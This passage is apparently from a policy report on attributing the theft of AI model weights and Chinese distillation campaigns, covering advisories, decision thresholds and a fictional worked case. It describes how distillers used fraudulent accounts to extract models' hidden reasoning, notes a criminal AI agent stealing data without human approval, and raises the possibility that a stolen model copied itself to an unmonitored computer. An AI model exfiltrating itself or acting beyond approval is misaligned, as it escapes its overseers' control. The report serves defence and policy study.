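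These measures did not stop the hacking. The hackers were still running FishHub in March 2026, 14 months after the American sanctions. An FBI supervisor told Tucker that the government would watch for attempts to rebuild after the latest seizures.

### Why an accusation takes so long

Much of the delay can pass before anyone discovers the intrusion. The SolarWinds hackers had been at work for about nine months before FireEye reported them, and Integrity's hackers had used Microscan since as early as 2017. Faster diplomacy can't shorten this part of the delay, but a laboratory that notices a huge transfer of data while it is happening avoids it.

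Analysis takes longer when victims are spread across several countries. According to CISA, the Salt Typhoon advisory used findings from investigations in multiple countries through July 2025. It appeared on 27 August, so the agencies spent four to eight weeks on final drafting and approval. Most of the 336 days in the table had passed before that drafting began.

Protecting sources can delay a response when officials have to find publishable evidence to replace what they must keep secret. It can also give them a reason to keep watching the hackers. In March 2026 the FBI knew that hackers were running FishHub, but it did not get its warrant until October. Outsiders can't tell whether it spent those seven months monitoring the hackers, finding more victims or preparing the advisory with its partners.

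Consulting allies doesn't have to take long. The Viasat accusation was the fastest in the table even though it needed the agreement of all 27 EU members. Russia had just invaded Ukraine, so few of those governments needed persuading. An accusation against China would probably take longer, because many of the same countries depend on Chinese trade.

Politics can delay an accusation even when the case is otherwise ready. American agencies pointed to Russia over SolarWinds on 5 January 2021, but the formal accusation and sanctions came 100 days later. Donald Trump, who had publicly suggested that China might be responsible, left office on 20 January, and Joe Biden then ordered a new intelligence review. The review may have improved the evidence, but part of the wait came from the change of president. Convenience also affects timing. Britain and its partners accused Russia over Viasat on the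 opening day of a British government conference where allied cyber officials were meeting.

These causes overlap, so nobody can divide the 139 days of the Exchange case neatly among them. Analysts may still be testing evidence while diplomats negotiate the text and ministers wait for a summit. If governments recorded when they detected the intrusion, settled on a suspect, cleared the evidence for release, received the last ally's agreement and made the decision, they could measure the causes and learn whether hiring more analysts or starting consultations earlier would save more time.

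Before a theft occurs, allies could agree on who may see a laboratory's logs, what each probability term means and which official can approve a statement overnight. The lead state could also let each ally publish its own findings on the same day, as with APT31, instead of insisting on one joint text, so that a cautious government would not weaken everyone else's statement.

### How quickly a stolen model loses value

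Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the leading model on its capability index stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks. In May 2026 it estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall.

None of the joint accusations in the table came within seven weeks (49 days), and only the Viasat accusation came within four months (about 120 days). If a response to stolen weights took as long as most of these cases, better models would probably exist by then, and the thief might be able to download one as good as the stolen model for free.

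Suppose someone steals a model on the day its developer releases it, and open models catch up 120 days later. Sanctions on day 75 could disrupt the last 45 days of the thief's advantage, but sanctions on day 123, as after SolarWinds, would come too late. If the thief copied the model 90 days before its release, the advantage would last 210 days, and sanctions 123 days after the theft could disrupt the last 87.

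The Epoch figures are only rough guides to a stolen model's useful life. The first measures how long a model holds first place, but a model that drops to second by a small margin can still do nearly all the same work. Seven weeks is also a median, so about half the models that reached first place stayed there longer.

The four-month lag is an average across many abilities at one moment. An open model can match a stolen one on tests but be worse at the task the thief cares about, such as finding software flaws. The lag could also grow if developers stopped publishing the weights of their best models.

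A thief can keep some of the benefit of a stolen model after it is out of date, because engineers could study its weights or use its answers to train their own models.

In other cases the model is worth less than its ranking suggests. A thief without enough advanced chips may be able to run the stolen model for only a few users, while its owner serves millions.

None of this justifies accusing a state on weaker evidence, and a late penalty may still discourage the next theft. But to limit what the thief gains from the current theft, a government needs measures it can take before it identifies the sponsor.

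### Early steps that a government can undo

In the Exchange case, the United States began responding months before it publicly blamed China. According to the US Department of Justice, the FBI and CISA published an advisory on 10 March 2021, eight days after Microsoft's disclosure. At the end of the month, hundreds of American computers still had web shells, small programs that let the hackers return. In April the department announced a court-authorised operation to remove web shells from hundreds of those computers. The government did not publicly blame China's Ministry of State Security until July. It could remove the web shells without proving who had sent the hackers, because it only needed proof that the shells were there.

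After a theft of weights, officials could first ask the company that rented out the receiving server to preserve its contents and suspend the customer's account. If the officials are wrong, the company can restore the account within minutes. If investigators have reason to suspect a particular AI developer, officials could postpone a decision on its pending applications for American chips. They could also privately ask the developer's government for help, which would give that government a chance to cooperate and create a dated record of any refusal.

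A restriction that the government can reverse may still do lasting harm. A developer that waits two months for chips may lose customers, even if the chips eventually arrive. Each restriction should therefore expire on a fixed date, perhaps after 30 days, unless investigators produce new evidence. Officials should also avoid explaining a delay in a way that amounts to an accusation, because ending the delay would not repair the developer's reputation.

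Suspending the server's account alerts the thieves that it has been found, and investigators can't undo that. The thieves may then delete files elsewhere or move the weights to a computer with no internet connection, so it is usually better to copy the server before suspending the account. If the weights are still arriving, though, the company should cut the connection at once, because a thief with only part of a model may be unable to run it.

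## How the United States attributed the distillation of its AI models

The closest public precedent for an accusation over stolen weights is the American dispute with China over distillation. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distillation in February 2026, and the White House made a similar charge in April without naming anyone. In September, three American security agencies named six companies in an accusation that no allied government signed.

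### Anthropic names three companies

On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using Claude's answers to improve their own models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. Anthropic attributed each campaign to a particular company with "high confidence", mostly from request metadata, such as each query's time and network address.

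| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says linked the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Metadata that led to specific researchers; the accounts also shared payment methods and timing |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its public product plans |

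Anthropic explained its attribution more fully here than it did for GTG-1002, when it never said what connected the group to China. But it published no addresses, account names or metadata, so outsiders couldn't check the links. Anthropic also argued in the post that distillation strengthens the case for limiting chip exports to China, a policy it has long supported. Anthropic's commercial and political interests are good reasons to ask for the underlying data.

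DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, but a small number of good answers can be useful. In one Chinese project that Reuters found, researchers turned about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model into 10,750 training examples, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

Other American companies made similar claims that month. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, as The Next Web reported, and Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

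In June Anthropic told American lawmakers that operators "affiliated with" Alibaba had run a larger campaign. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily match. Many of the accounts might have seemed ordinary alone, so Anthropic had to look for accounts acting together.

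### The White House memorandum

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. His memorandum, NSTM-4, described methods such as proxy accounts but named no company, as Even Keel News (2026) noted. Like the European Union's statement on Microsoft Exchange, it pointed to a country without identifying who there was responsible.

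According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the memo said the government had information indicating that the campaigns were happening. Kratsios made a stronger claim on X, writing that the United States "has evidence", MeriTalk reported. Neither statement gave a probability, and the public could not see the information or the evidence. The memo also acknowledged that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Defense One, 2026).

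### The September advisory

On 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) made the accusation much more specific. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They stated as fact that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of the companies' AI development. They used "likely" only for what the Chinese government knew.

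In *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, Stan (2026) called the detail about each company "unusually specific". For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the advisory lists the American models each company used, when it used them and the skills it wanted from them. But those passages don't explain how the agencies linked the queries to either company.

The agencies also don't explain how they knew what the companies did with the answers. The advisory states that Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic could see Moonshot's questions but not its training files. The agencies would have needed an informant or access to Moonshot's computers, or would have had to infer the training from the questions and their timing. The NSA may well have had such a source, but readers can't tell. They also can't tell how much of the case came from Anthropic and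 OpenAI, so the advisory may not independently confirm what those companies had already said.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* summarises the warning signs the agencies gave AI providers, including accounts that never go idle, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. These signs can help a provider find suspicious accounts, but they don't identify the company behind them. A reseller with thousands of ordinary customers could produce much the same traffic.

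### What "awareness" claims

The agencies make two different claims about what the Chinese government likely knew. In the summary, they write that the six companies extracted the data "likely with Chinese government awareness". In the section on attribution, they write that China's AI sector turned to a strategy of distillation, "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". Officials could easily know that an industry relies on distillation without knowing that particular companies use fraudulent accounts.

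If the agencies were using the American intelligence scale, "likely" means a 55–80% chance, which leaves a 20–45% chance that the government did not know. Neither sentence gives a confidence level or identifies which officials knew or when they found out.

The agencies did not claim in either sentence that Beijing had ordered, paid for or helped with the distillation, and knowledge alone doesn't meet Article 8. On Healey's spectrum, knowledge would fit level 3, "ignored", only if officials could have acted and chose not to. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as tacitly encouraged but not directed by leaders in Beijing. Tacit encouragement would be level 4, a more serious charge than knowledge.

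The best public evidence that the Chinese government encouraged distillation comes from Reuters' review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which The Straits Times published in November. In January, eight Chinese government agencies had issued a policy package that supported distillation for industrial uses. But the government documents did not tell companies to distill American models, and encouraging a standard technique is different from encouraging companies to open false accounts.

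Reuters also reported that US Commerce Department officials had raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026, so Chinese officials almost certainly knew of the allegations by then. This doesn't show what they knew in late 2024, when the agencies say the campaigns began.

### Dates that don't fit

The advisory says that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, before most of the 12 models came out.

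| Public release | Models on the DeepSeek list |
|---|---|
| Before R1 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| February to May 2025 | Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview |
| July to September 2025 | Grok 4 (9 July), Claude Opus 4.1 (5 August), GPT-5 (7 August), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September) |
| Unclear | "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which don't exactly match any product name |

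Eight of the 12 models were released too late to help train the original R1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, came out at the end of September 2025, so DeepSeek could hardly have distilled it by the middle of that year.

The mismatch between the models listed and the end date could plausibly be an honest mistake. DeepSeek kept updating both models, releasing V3.1 in August 2025 and V3.2 later that year. If the agencies meant the whole V3 series, their list could be right and the end date wrong. They may also have combined evidence from several periods without adjusting the dates.

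The entry for MiniMax has a similar problem. It says MiniMax used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve its M2 model. M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, so this claim can only be true of a later version of M2. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published, so Moonshot would not have needed a false account to use it.

The claim about Kimi K3 is harder to dismiss on timing. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, American export controls interrupted access to it until about the end of that month, and K3 came out in July. That left only a few weeks to distill it, but developers often use distilled answers late in training.

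These errors matter most for the advisory's criticism of DeepSeek's reported training cost. The agencies call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure comes from DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3, so a model released in 2025 could not have supplied any of V3's training data. DeepSeek might have used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, but the agencies would need to show that separately.

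The errors in version 1.0 of the advisory matter because the agencies published so little of their evidence that readers have to trust them to be careful, and here they were careless. The errors do not show that DeepSeek is innocent, and they barely affect the case against the other companies. To correct them fully, the agencies need to move the end date and specify which releases of V3 and R1 they mean.

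### Who asked and who trained

Resellers complicate the evidence against all six companies. Uren describes a grey market of "transfer stations", which sell access to American models by passing on customers' queries and hiding where they came from. Their customers include professors, students and programmers as well as AI companies. Some transfer stations also sell records of their customers' questions and the models' answers to Chinese developers.

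A developer could therefore train on Claude's answers without sending Claude a question. A company's engineers might also use Claude to write software without training a model on its replies. The agencies say MiniMax used Anthropic's Claude Code for both internal programming and distillation. Metadata that leads to a company's staff shows who sent the questions, but investigators need other evidence to show that the company trained on the answers.

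The questions can provide some of that evidence. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers, which is useful for teaching another model to reason. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax's accounts moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Unrelated customers would be unlikely to switch all at once, although a reseller could have switched them.

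Published research is easier to check than any of the accusations. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. That is good evidence that Alibaba used distillation, but not that it did so covertly or through false accounts.

### Replies from Beijing and the companies

China's Commerce Ministry responded on 9 September, calling the accusation "baseless" and distillation a common practice, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It said American companies extensively distill Chinese models, and criticised the regional restrictions in American terms of service. It also promised "countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, apparently meaning retaliation in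 general, not the narrower legal remedy of the same name.

The ministry mostly defended distillation and did not specifically deny that the six companies had done it. Its charge of double standards has some merit, because writers and artists are suing American AI companies over their training data, but it doesn't address the claim about fraudulent accounts.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately comment on the advisory, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Moonshot had already denied in July that K3's gains came from distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture, though distillation and the architecture changes could both have contributed.

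Outsiders have questioned the claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that engineering, algorithms and data mattered too. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, which refines an existing model. Building the basic model takes a lot of computing power, which distillation does not supply.

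But distillation also appears to matter a lot to some developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* quotes an unnamed person who said better American safeguards had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model. If that is true, Z.AI was relying on answers from American models for at least part of its training.

### Penalties so far

The United States does not appear to have penalised any company for distillation by early December 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in July that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table". *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that no Entity List action over distillation had followed.

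An official committee approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025 as a security risk, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), but the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Lack of proof was probably not the main reason for the delay. A bill that a House committee advanced in April would create a public list of companies responsible for distillation and authorise sanctions against them.

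Meanwhile the government has restricted Chinese developers on grounds that did not require it to prove anything about distillation. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Four days later the Commerce Department put Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, on the Entity List, citing a risk that it would divert advanced chips. Alibaba says Apex has never done so, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*.

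### How the proof differs from a weight theft

| Question | Distillation | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| What can the victim see? | Accounts, payments and often the full questions and answers | File access and the size of outgoing transfers, but rarely their contents |
| How did the taker get in? | Perhaps as a paying customer who broke the terms of service | Usually through a break-in or a dishonest insider |
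| Who is the likely suspect? | A company that sells AI models | A company, a criminal or an intelligence service |
| What can a comparison of weights show? | Nothing about distillation, because the new model has its own weights | That one model derives from the other |
| What is hardest to prove? | That the company trained on the answers, and how much it gained | Who took the weights, and for whom |

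A distiller has to query the model repeatedly, which gives the provider many chances to identify it, while someone stealing the weights may need only one successful transfer. The provider therefore often has better evidence about a distiller, but distillation may be less clearly wrongful than stealing weights. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and breaking a company's terms of service is normally a matter for a civil lawsuit. Opening accounts with false identities could amount to fraud, and a provider might argue that its model's hidden reasoning is a trade secret, though that argument would be weaker for answers it sells to anyone who pays.

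The state's role also matters less, because the United States could sanction or sue a distiller without proving that Beijing knew anything.

Providers might be able to collect the missing evidence about training. The agencies advise providers to secretly alter the answers they give confirmed distillers, to make those answers less useful. A provider could also put a harmless but distinctive pattern in the answers it sends to suspect accounts. If a Chinese company's model later reproduced the pattern, the match would connect those answers to the model's training. Investigators would still have to find out whether the company had run the accounts or bought the answers from a reseller.

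## A worked case of stolen weights

The following case and its numbers are fictional. An engineer at an American AI laboratory checks an unusually high network bill and finds that one machine sent 3.1 terabytes to a rented server abroad over nine nights, the last of them three weeks ago. The traffic stayed below 100 megabits per second, too slow to set off an alarm. The laboratory deletes its traffic records after 30 days, so it would start losing records from the first night tomorrow. The head of security stops the deletion, copies the logs and calls the FBI.

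By the end of the week the analysts have made three judgements.

**There is a 98% chance that someone took the weights.** A backup account read every weight file of an unreleased model an hour before the first transfer. The packed files come to about 3 terabytes, and the sending machine holds traces of a deleted archive. The other 2% allows for a backup that somebody forgot to record.

**A known state contractor probably did it (85%).** One of the intruder's programs shares code with programs from four of the contractor's earlier break-ins, and the intruder split the archive in the contractor's usual way. But a security company published a sample of that code last year, so someone else could have copied it. Commands arrived at all hours, probably from an AI agent, so their timing doesn't help show where the operators live.

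**If the contractor did it, there is an 80% chance that a foreign intelligence ministry directed the theft.** The ministry is the contractor's main customer. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a real company like this in Nanjing, which the hacking group QTFY worked for and whose clients included China's army and its Ministry of State Security. As with i-Soon, though, a client list doesn't show who ordered a particular theft.

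The ministry's motive adds little to the 80%. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn's (2026) testimony to a US congressional commission, describes even China's incentives to steal American AI as mixed. China blocks American AI services and worries about depending on foreign technology. But the best models now help with hacking, and if a developer withholds a model, a foreign government may have to steal it to learn what it can do.

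The probability of the whole claim is 0.98 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.67, or 67%.

### The intercepted message

Eleven days later, an allied intelligence service passes on an intercepted message in which a ministry official asked the contractor's manager when the laboratory's model would arrive. The message was sent two days before the first transfer. The analysts raise both the second and third judgements to 95%, which brings the probability of the whole claim to 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 88%.

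| What happened | First estimate | After the message |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor took the weights at the ministry's direction | 67% | 88% |
| The contractor took them without direction | 17% | 5% |
| Someone else took them | 15% | 5% |
| Nobody took them | 2% | 2% |

(The first column adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

Before the message arrived, it was slightly more likely that the contractor had acted alone than that someone else had stolen the weights. Investigators who studied only the malware would not have addressed that doubt.

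The message strengthened two judgements, so both would be weaker if it were false. Suppose the analysts later think there is a one in ten chance that somebody planted the message, and that the claim would be only 30% likely if somebody had. The estimate falls to 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.30, or about 82%.

### A threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the state is guilty, B the gain from punishing it if it is, and C the harm from punishing it if it isn't. Doing nothing counts as zero. The expected result of acting is

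pB − (1 − p)C.

This is positive when p(B + C) is greater than C, so the government should act when

p > C / (B + C).

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses an equivalent rule in a mathematical model of cyber deterrence. The defender gains y from hitting the guilty party and loses 1 − y from hitting an innocent one, so it retaliates when the probability of guilt is at least 1 − y.

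The values of B and C below are made up to illustrate the formula.

| Response against the ministry | B | C | Threshold | At 67% | At 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public accusation | 2 | 1 | 33% | Act | Act |
| Sanctions | 1 | 3 | 75% | Don't act | Act |
| Destructive operation | 1 | 19 | 95% | Don't act | Don't act |

The message therefore changes only the decision on sanctions. If officials want to sanction the contractor without making a claim about the ministry, they need only the first two judgements. The probability that both are correct is 0.98 × 0.85, or 83%, before the message arrives. If B and C were the same for the contractor, the government could sanction it almost two weeks sooner.

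A 33% threshold for a public accusation looks too low, because it would allow a government to accuse a state that was probably innocent. An official who finds that unacceptable must think a false accusation does more harm than C = 1 represents. Changing the values can reverse the other answers too.

| Response | Change in C | New threshold | At 67% | At 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public accusation | From 1 to 4 | 67% | Too close to call | Act |
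| Sanctions | From 3 to 1 | 50% | Act | Act |
| Sanctions | From 3 to 9 | 90% | Don't act | Don't act |
| Destructive operation | From 19 to 4 | 80% | Don't act | Act |

Only the ratio of C to B matters, so officials don't have to assign a value to either. Ministers can debate that ratio more usefully than whether the evidence feels strong enough. They can then compare it with the odds of guilt, which are 2 to 1 at 67% and about 7.7 to 1 at 88%. After the message, sanctions make sense if the harm of punishing an innocent state would be less than about 7.7 times the benefit of punishing a guilty one.

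The last row of the table shows that an official who wants a destructive operation can use the formula to justify one by understating the harm of a mistake. Officials should therefore settle B and C before they have a suspect.

### The cost of waiting

More evidence is useful only if it could change the decision, and it may arrive too late. Suppose the estimate is 67% and the government can wait a month while its spies search for better evidence. The search will either raise the estimate to 88% or lower it to 30%. For the current estimate to be consistent with those two results, the chance of the higher one must be about 63%, because 0.63 × 88% + 0.37 × 30% is roughly 67%.

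| | Public accusation | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected result of the best choice now | 1.00 (accuse) | 0 (do nothing) |
| Expected result of waiting, before the cost of delay | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| Most that the delay may cost | 0.04 | 0.34 |

The government should therefore wait before imposing sanctions unless the harm from delay would exceed 0.34. For the accusation alone, waiting would help little, because the government would accuse the ministry at 67% anyway and the search would reduce its expected loss only slightly. But an early accusation could ruin the search by warning the people whose messages the spies hope to read, which may be reason enough to wait.

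Delay also raises the threshold, because punishing a thief achieves less as the stolen model goes out of date. Suppose the gain from sanctions falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 120 days, which is about how far Epoch AI estimated open models lagged behind the best ones.

| Days of delay | B | Threshold for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 75% |
| 30 | 0.75 | 80% |
| 60 | 0.5 | 86% |
| 90 | 0.25 | 92% |

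At 88%, the case for sanctions disappears after about 73 days, and the fastest joint accusation in the earlier table of real cases took 75 days.

But sanctions also discourage future thefts, and that benefit doesn't necessarily shrink as the stolen model loses value. If lasting deterrence makes up half of B, the threshold never rises above 86%, so 88% remains enough however long the government takes. Before anyone claims that time is running out, officials should decide how much of B comes from limiting the present thief's gains and how much from deterring future thieves.

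### What the formula omits

A response can pass the test and still be illegal, as using force over a copied model almost certainly would be.

In the formula, punishing a guilty state counts as a gain, but a guilty state can retaliate too. If the harm from its retaliation would exceed the benefit of the punishment, B is negative and no amount of proof justifies acting.

The government may be 88% sure, but allies who can't see the intercepted message have only the evidence that supports 67% confidence. If sanctions need their help, the response may depend on the lower figure.

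The officials estimating p, B and C may want a particular result. In 1998, three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel broke into US military networks while Washington was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. Baliga and colleagues recount that investigators first blamed Iraq, and that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from.

Trade and diplomacy create similar pressures in disputes over AI. According to The Next Web, the White House made its April 2026 accusation about distillation three weeks before a planned Trump-Xi summit, and the issue was partly a negotiating chip. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in July several senior officials, including the Treasury secretary and the US trade representative, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of intellectual property theft. They said it had copied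 Anthropic's Fable model. That month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models.

By September OpenAI had more evidence. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes about 16,000 attempts to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models through more than 4,000 accounts. OpenAI said people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign, but it wasn't sure that all the operators were a single actor. The officials' accusation may have been right, but someone who won't benefit from a finding of guilt should still check the estimate before ministers use it.

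### Does a high threshold reward careful thieves?

If a government won't retaliate unless its analysts are at least 75% confident who stole a model, thieves have a reason to hide enough evidence to keep that confidence at 67%. Suppose a careful intelligence service leaves enough evidence to reach the threshold, and so faces sanctions, in one theft out of five. Each time sanctions are imposed, they would have to cost the service more than five times what a stolen model is worth to outweigh its expected gains.

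Careful thieves are also getting better tools for hiding their identity. CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* argues that China's hackers are far harder to identify because thousands of them route their traffic through covert networks. Lawfare describes a hacking group that uses AI to produce more families of malware, partly to hinder attribution. Lee cites a July 2026 intrusion in which up to eight AI agents took more than 2,500 personnel records from Taiwanese government systems over four days. The Israeli security company that reported it could not tell which AI model the agents used, and Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion but did not name its source.

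Baliga and colleagues also argue that better evidence can sometimes weaken deterrence. In one of their examples, a defender sees a suspicious server in three-quarters of attacks, but also in a quarter of cases where nobody has attacked. It retaliates two-thirds of the time when it sees the server. It then learns to recognise a piece of code that only the attacker uses, though it finds the code in only a quarter of attacks. Seeing the server without the code now looks more like a false alarm, so the defender retaliates only a third of the time when this happens. The attacker responds by attacking in a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

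Something similar could happen after a few successful investigations of stolen models. If ministers got used to seeing intercepted messages, they might dismiss a good case that had only logs and malware. The effect depends on thieves knowing roughly how the government weighs evidence, which they could learn from its past decisions.

The usual reply is that punishing the wrong nuclear power could do far more harm than letting a thief escape. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky warn that hitting back after every cyberattack risks retaliation against the wrong party and a "potentially catastrophic conflict". As a made-up example, suppose a destructive operation against an innocent state has a 1% chance of starting a war, and the war would do 10,000 times as much harm as punishing the real thief would do good. C is then 100 and the threshold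 is 99%.

Lowering the threshold also weakens deterrence because it leads governments to punish more innocent states. If a government sanctions states on evidence that makes guilt 67% likely, about a third of those it punishes will be innocent. In the model, the extra risk of punishment that comes with an attack is what deters a state. If a state faces a 70% chance of sanctions when it steals and a 30% chance when it doesn't, not stealing lowers its risk by only 40 percentage points.

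The reply is convincing for destructive operations but much less so for milder measures. An advisory, a suspended server account or a delayed chip licence can't plausibly start a nuclear war, and none requires 95% certainty. Another article on Just Security similarly recommends a phased use of existing legal powers against distillation.

However, Baliga and colleagues find that adding a weaker response can undermine deterrence, because unsure defenders will choose it when they would otherwise have hit harder. Adding a more destructive response always improves deterrence in their model. But the model leaves out some dangers of the most destructive weapons, such as making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal, so that result is a poor guide to relations between nuclear powers.

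A government should therefore keep a high threshold of proof for any destructive response and accept that some careful thieves will escape severe punishment. The milder measures can still reduce what those thieves gain, and laboratories can make the next theft harder.

### What writers on AI deterrence say about proof

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a response much more drastic than sanctions. They describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a system of deterrence in which a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They compare it to nuclear deterrence.

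Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence partly because of attribution. A country under nuclear attack knows who fired the missiles, but advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, and a swarm of AI agents might have no clear operator to punish. They also note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They don't propose a standard of proof.

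A commenter on their essay defends the sabotage proposal and says that stealing a model's weights is arguably "a type of maiming attack", because it narrows the gap between two states. Governments that accepted this might value punishing the thief more highly. If B rose from 1 to 5 and C stayed at 19, the threshold for a destructive operation would fall from 95% to 79%, and the 88% in the invented case would be enough. But a state that saw the theft as a strategic attack might also expect a fiercer reply, which would lower B and could make it negative.

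In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) model a defender that can't reliably identify its attacker. In some outcomes, the defender deters an attack by signalling that it can retaliate. Baliga and colleagues find that committing to a policy in advance improves deterrence, but that the best policy may call for less retaliation after especially ambiguous attacks. Both results are reasons to decide on a response before a theft occurs, but neither justifies promising to punish somebody after every theft.

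### Evidence to have before each response

| Response | Evidence needed | Reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the receiving server's account | Records linking the server to the transfer | Nobody has copied the server yet and the transfer is already complete |
| Warn other laboratories | Indicators of compromise from the logs | An indicator would expose a secret source |
| Protest in private | A plausible sponsor, and something officials can safely show | An arrest or seizure is only days away |
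| Accuse the contractor | Private code, servers or mistakes that identify it | The match depends on tools anyone could copy |
| Accuse the ministry | An order or close supervision, ideally from two independent sources | The claim depends on a client list or on motive |
| Sanction the contractor | The case for accusing it, in a form that would survive a legal challenge | Officials can't defend the case without secret evidence |
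| Sanction an AI developer that has the model | A provenance match, and evidence that the developer knew or should have known about the theft | The developer may have downloaded a leaked copy in good faith |
| Take countermeasures | A breach of international law, and an attribution other governments would find reasonable | Lawyers can't identify the rule that the state broke |
| Carry out a destructive operation | A lawful basis and near-certainty about the sponsor | The state only copied a model |

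### Other culprits to exclude

The thief in the invented case may have been an insider. The backup account may have belonged to an employee, or someone may have used it from inside the building. Door and device records should help settle this. An outsider may also have paid or threatened the employee, so finding an insider doesn't rule out a state.

A ransom demand or an offer to sell the model would point to a criminal. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee suggests that another country might pay over $100 million for a frontier model, but doubts that weights are worth much to a seller if open models are only a few months behind. A criminal may also have taken the model without planning to. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes a criminal AI agent with instructions to find targets and steal data without asking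 a person for approval. The agent ran on strangers' AI models, so the provider's records could lead investigators to another victim.

A rival company could have hired the same contractor. Investigators should look for payments, and run a provenance test if the rival releases a similar model. The OpenAI campaign is a warning that people linked to one company may be only some of those involved.

Commands that arrive day and night at machine speed are a reason to suspect **a stray AI agent**, and to have the laboratory and other developers search their test records. Banerjee also raises the possibility that the stolen model copied itself to a computer that nobody monitored. In that case, an instance of the model should have been running inside the network when the transfer began.

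A third state could disguise itself well by imitating a contractor with a recognisable style. Baliga and colleagues find that hackers are more likely to imitate a group that attacks often and is easy to identify. They cite Russian hackers who used Iranian tools in the Middle East. Analysts should look for details that an impostor would have missed, as they did with Olympic Destroyer.

What the thief does with the copy may also narrow the list of suspects. Banerjee thinks a government would be unlikely to publish a stolen model, because exposure of the theft would damage its diplomatic relations, whereas activists might steal one in order to release it. If the weights appear online within weeks, the case against the ministry weakens.

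### What to arrange before a theft

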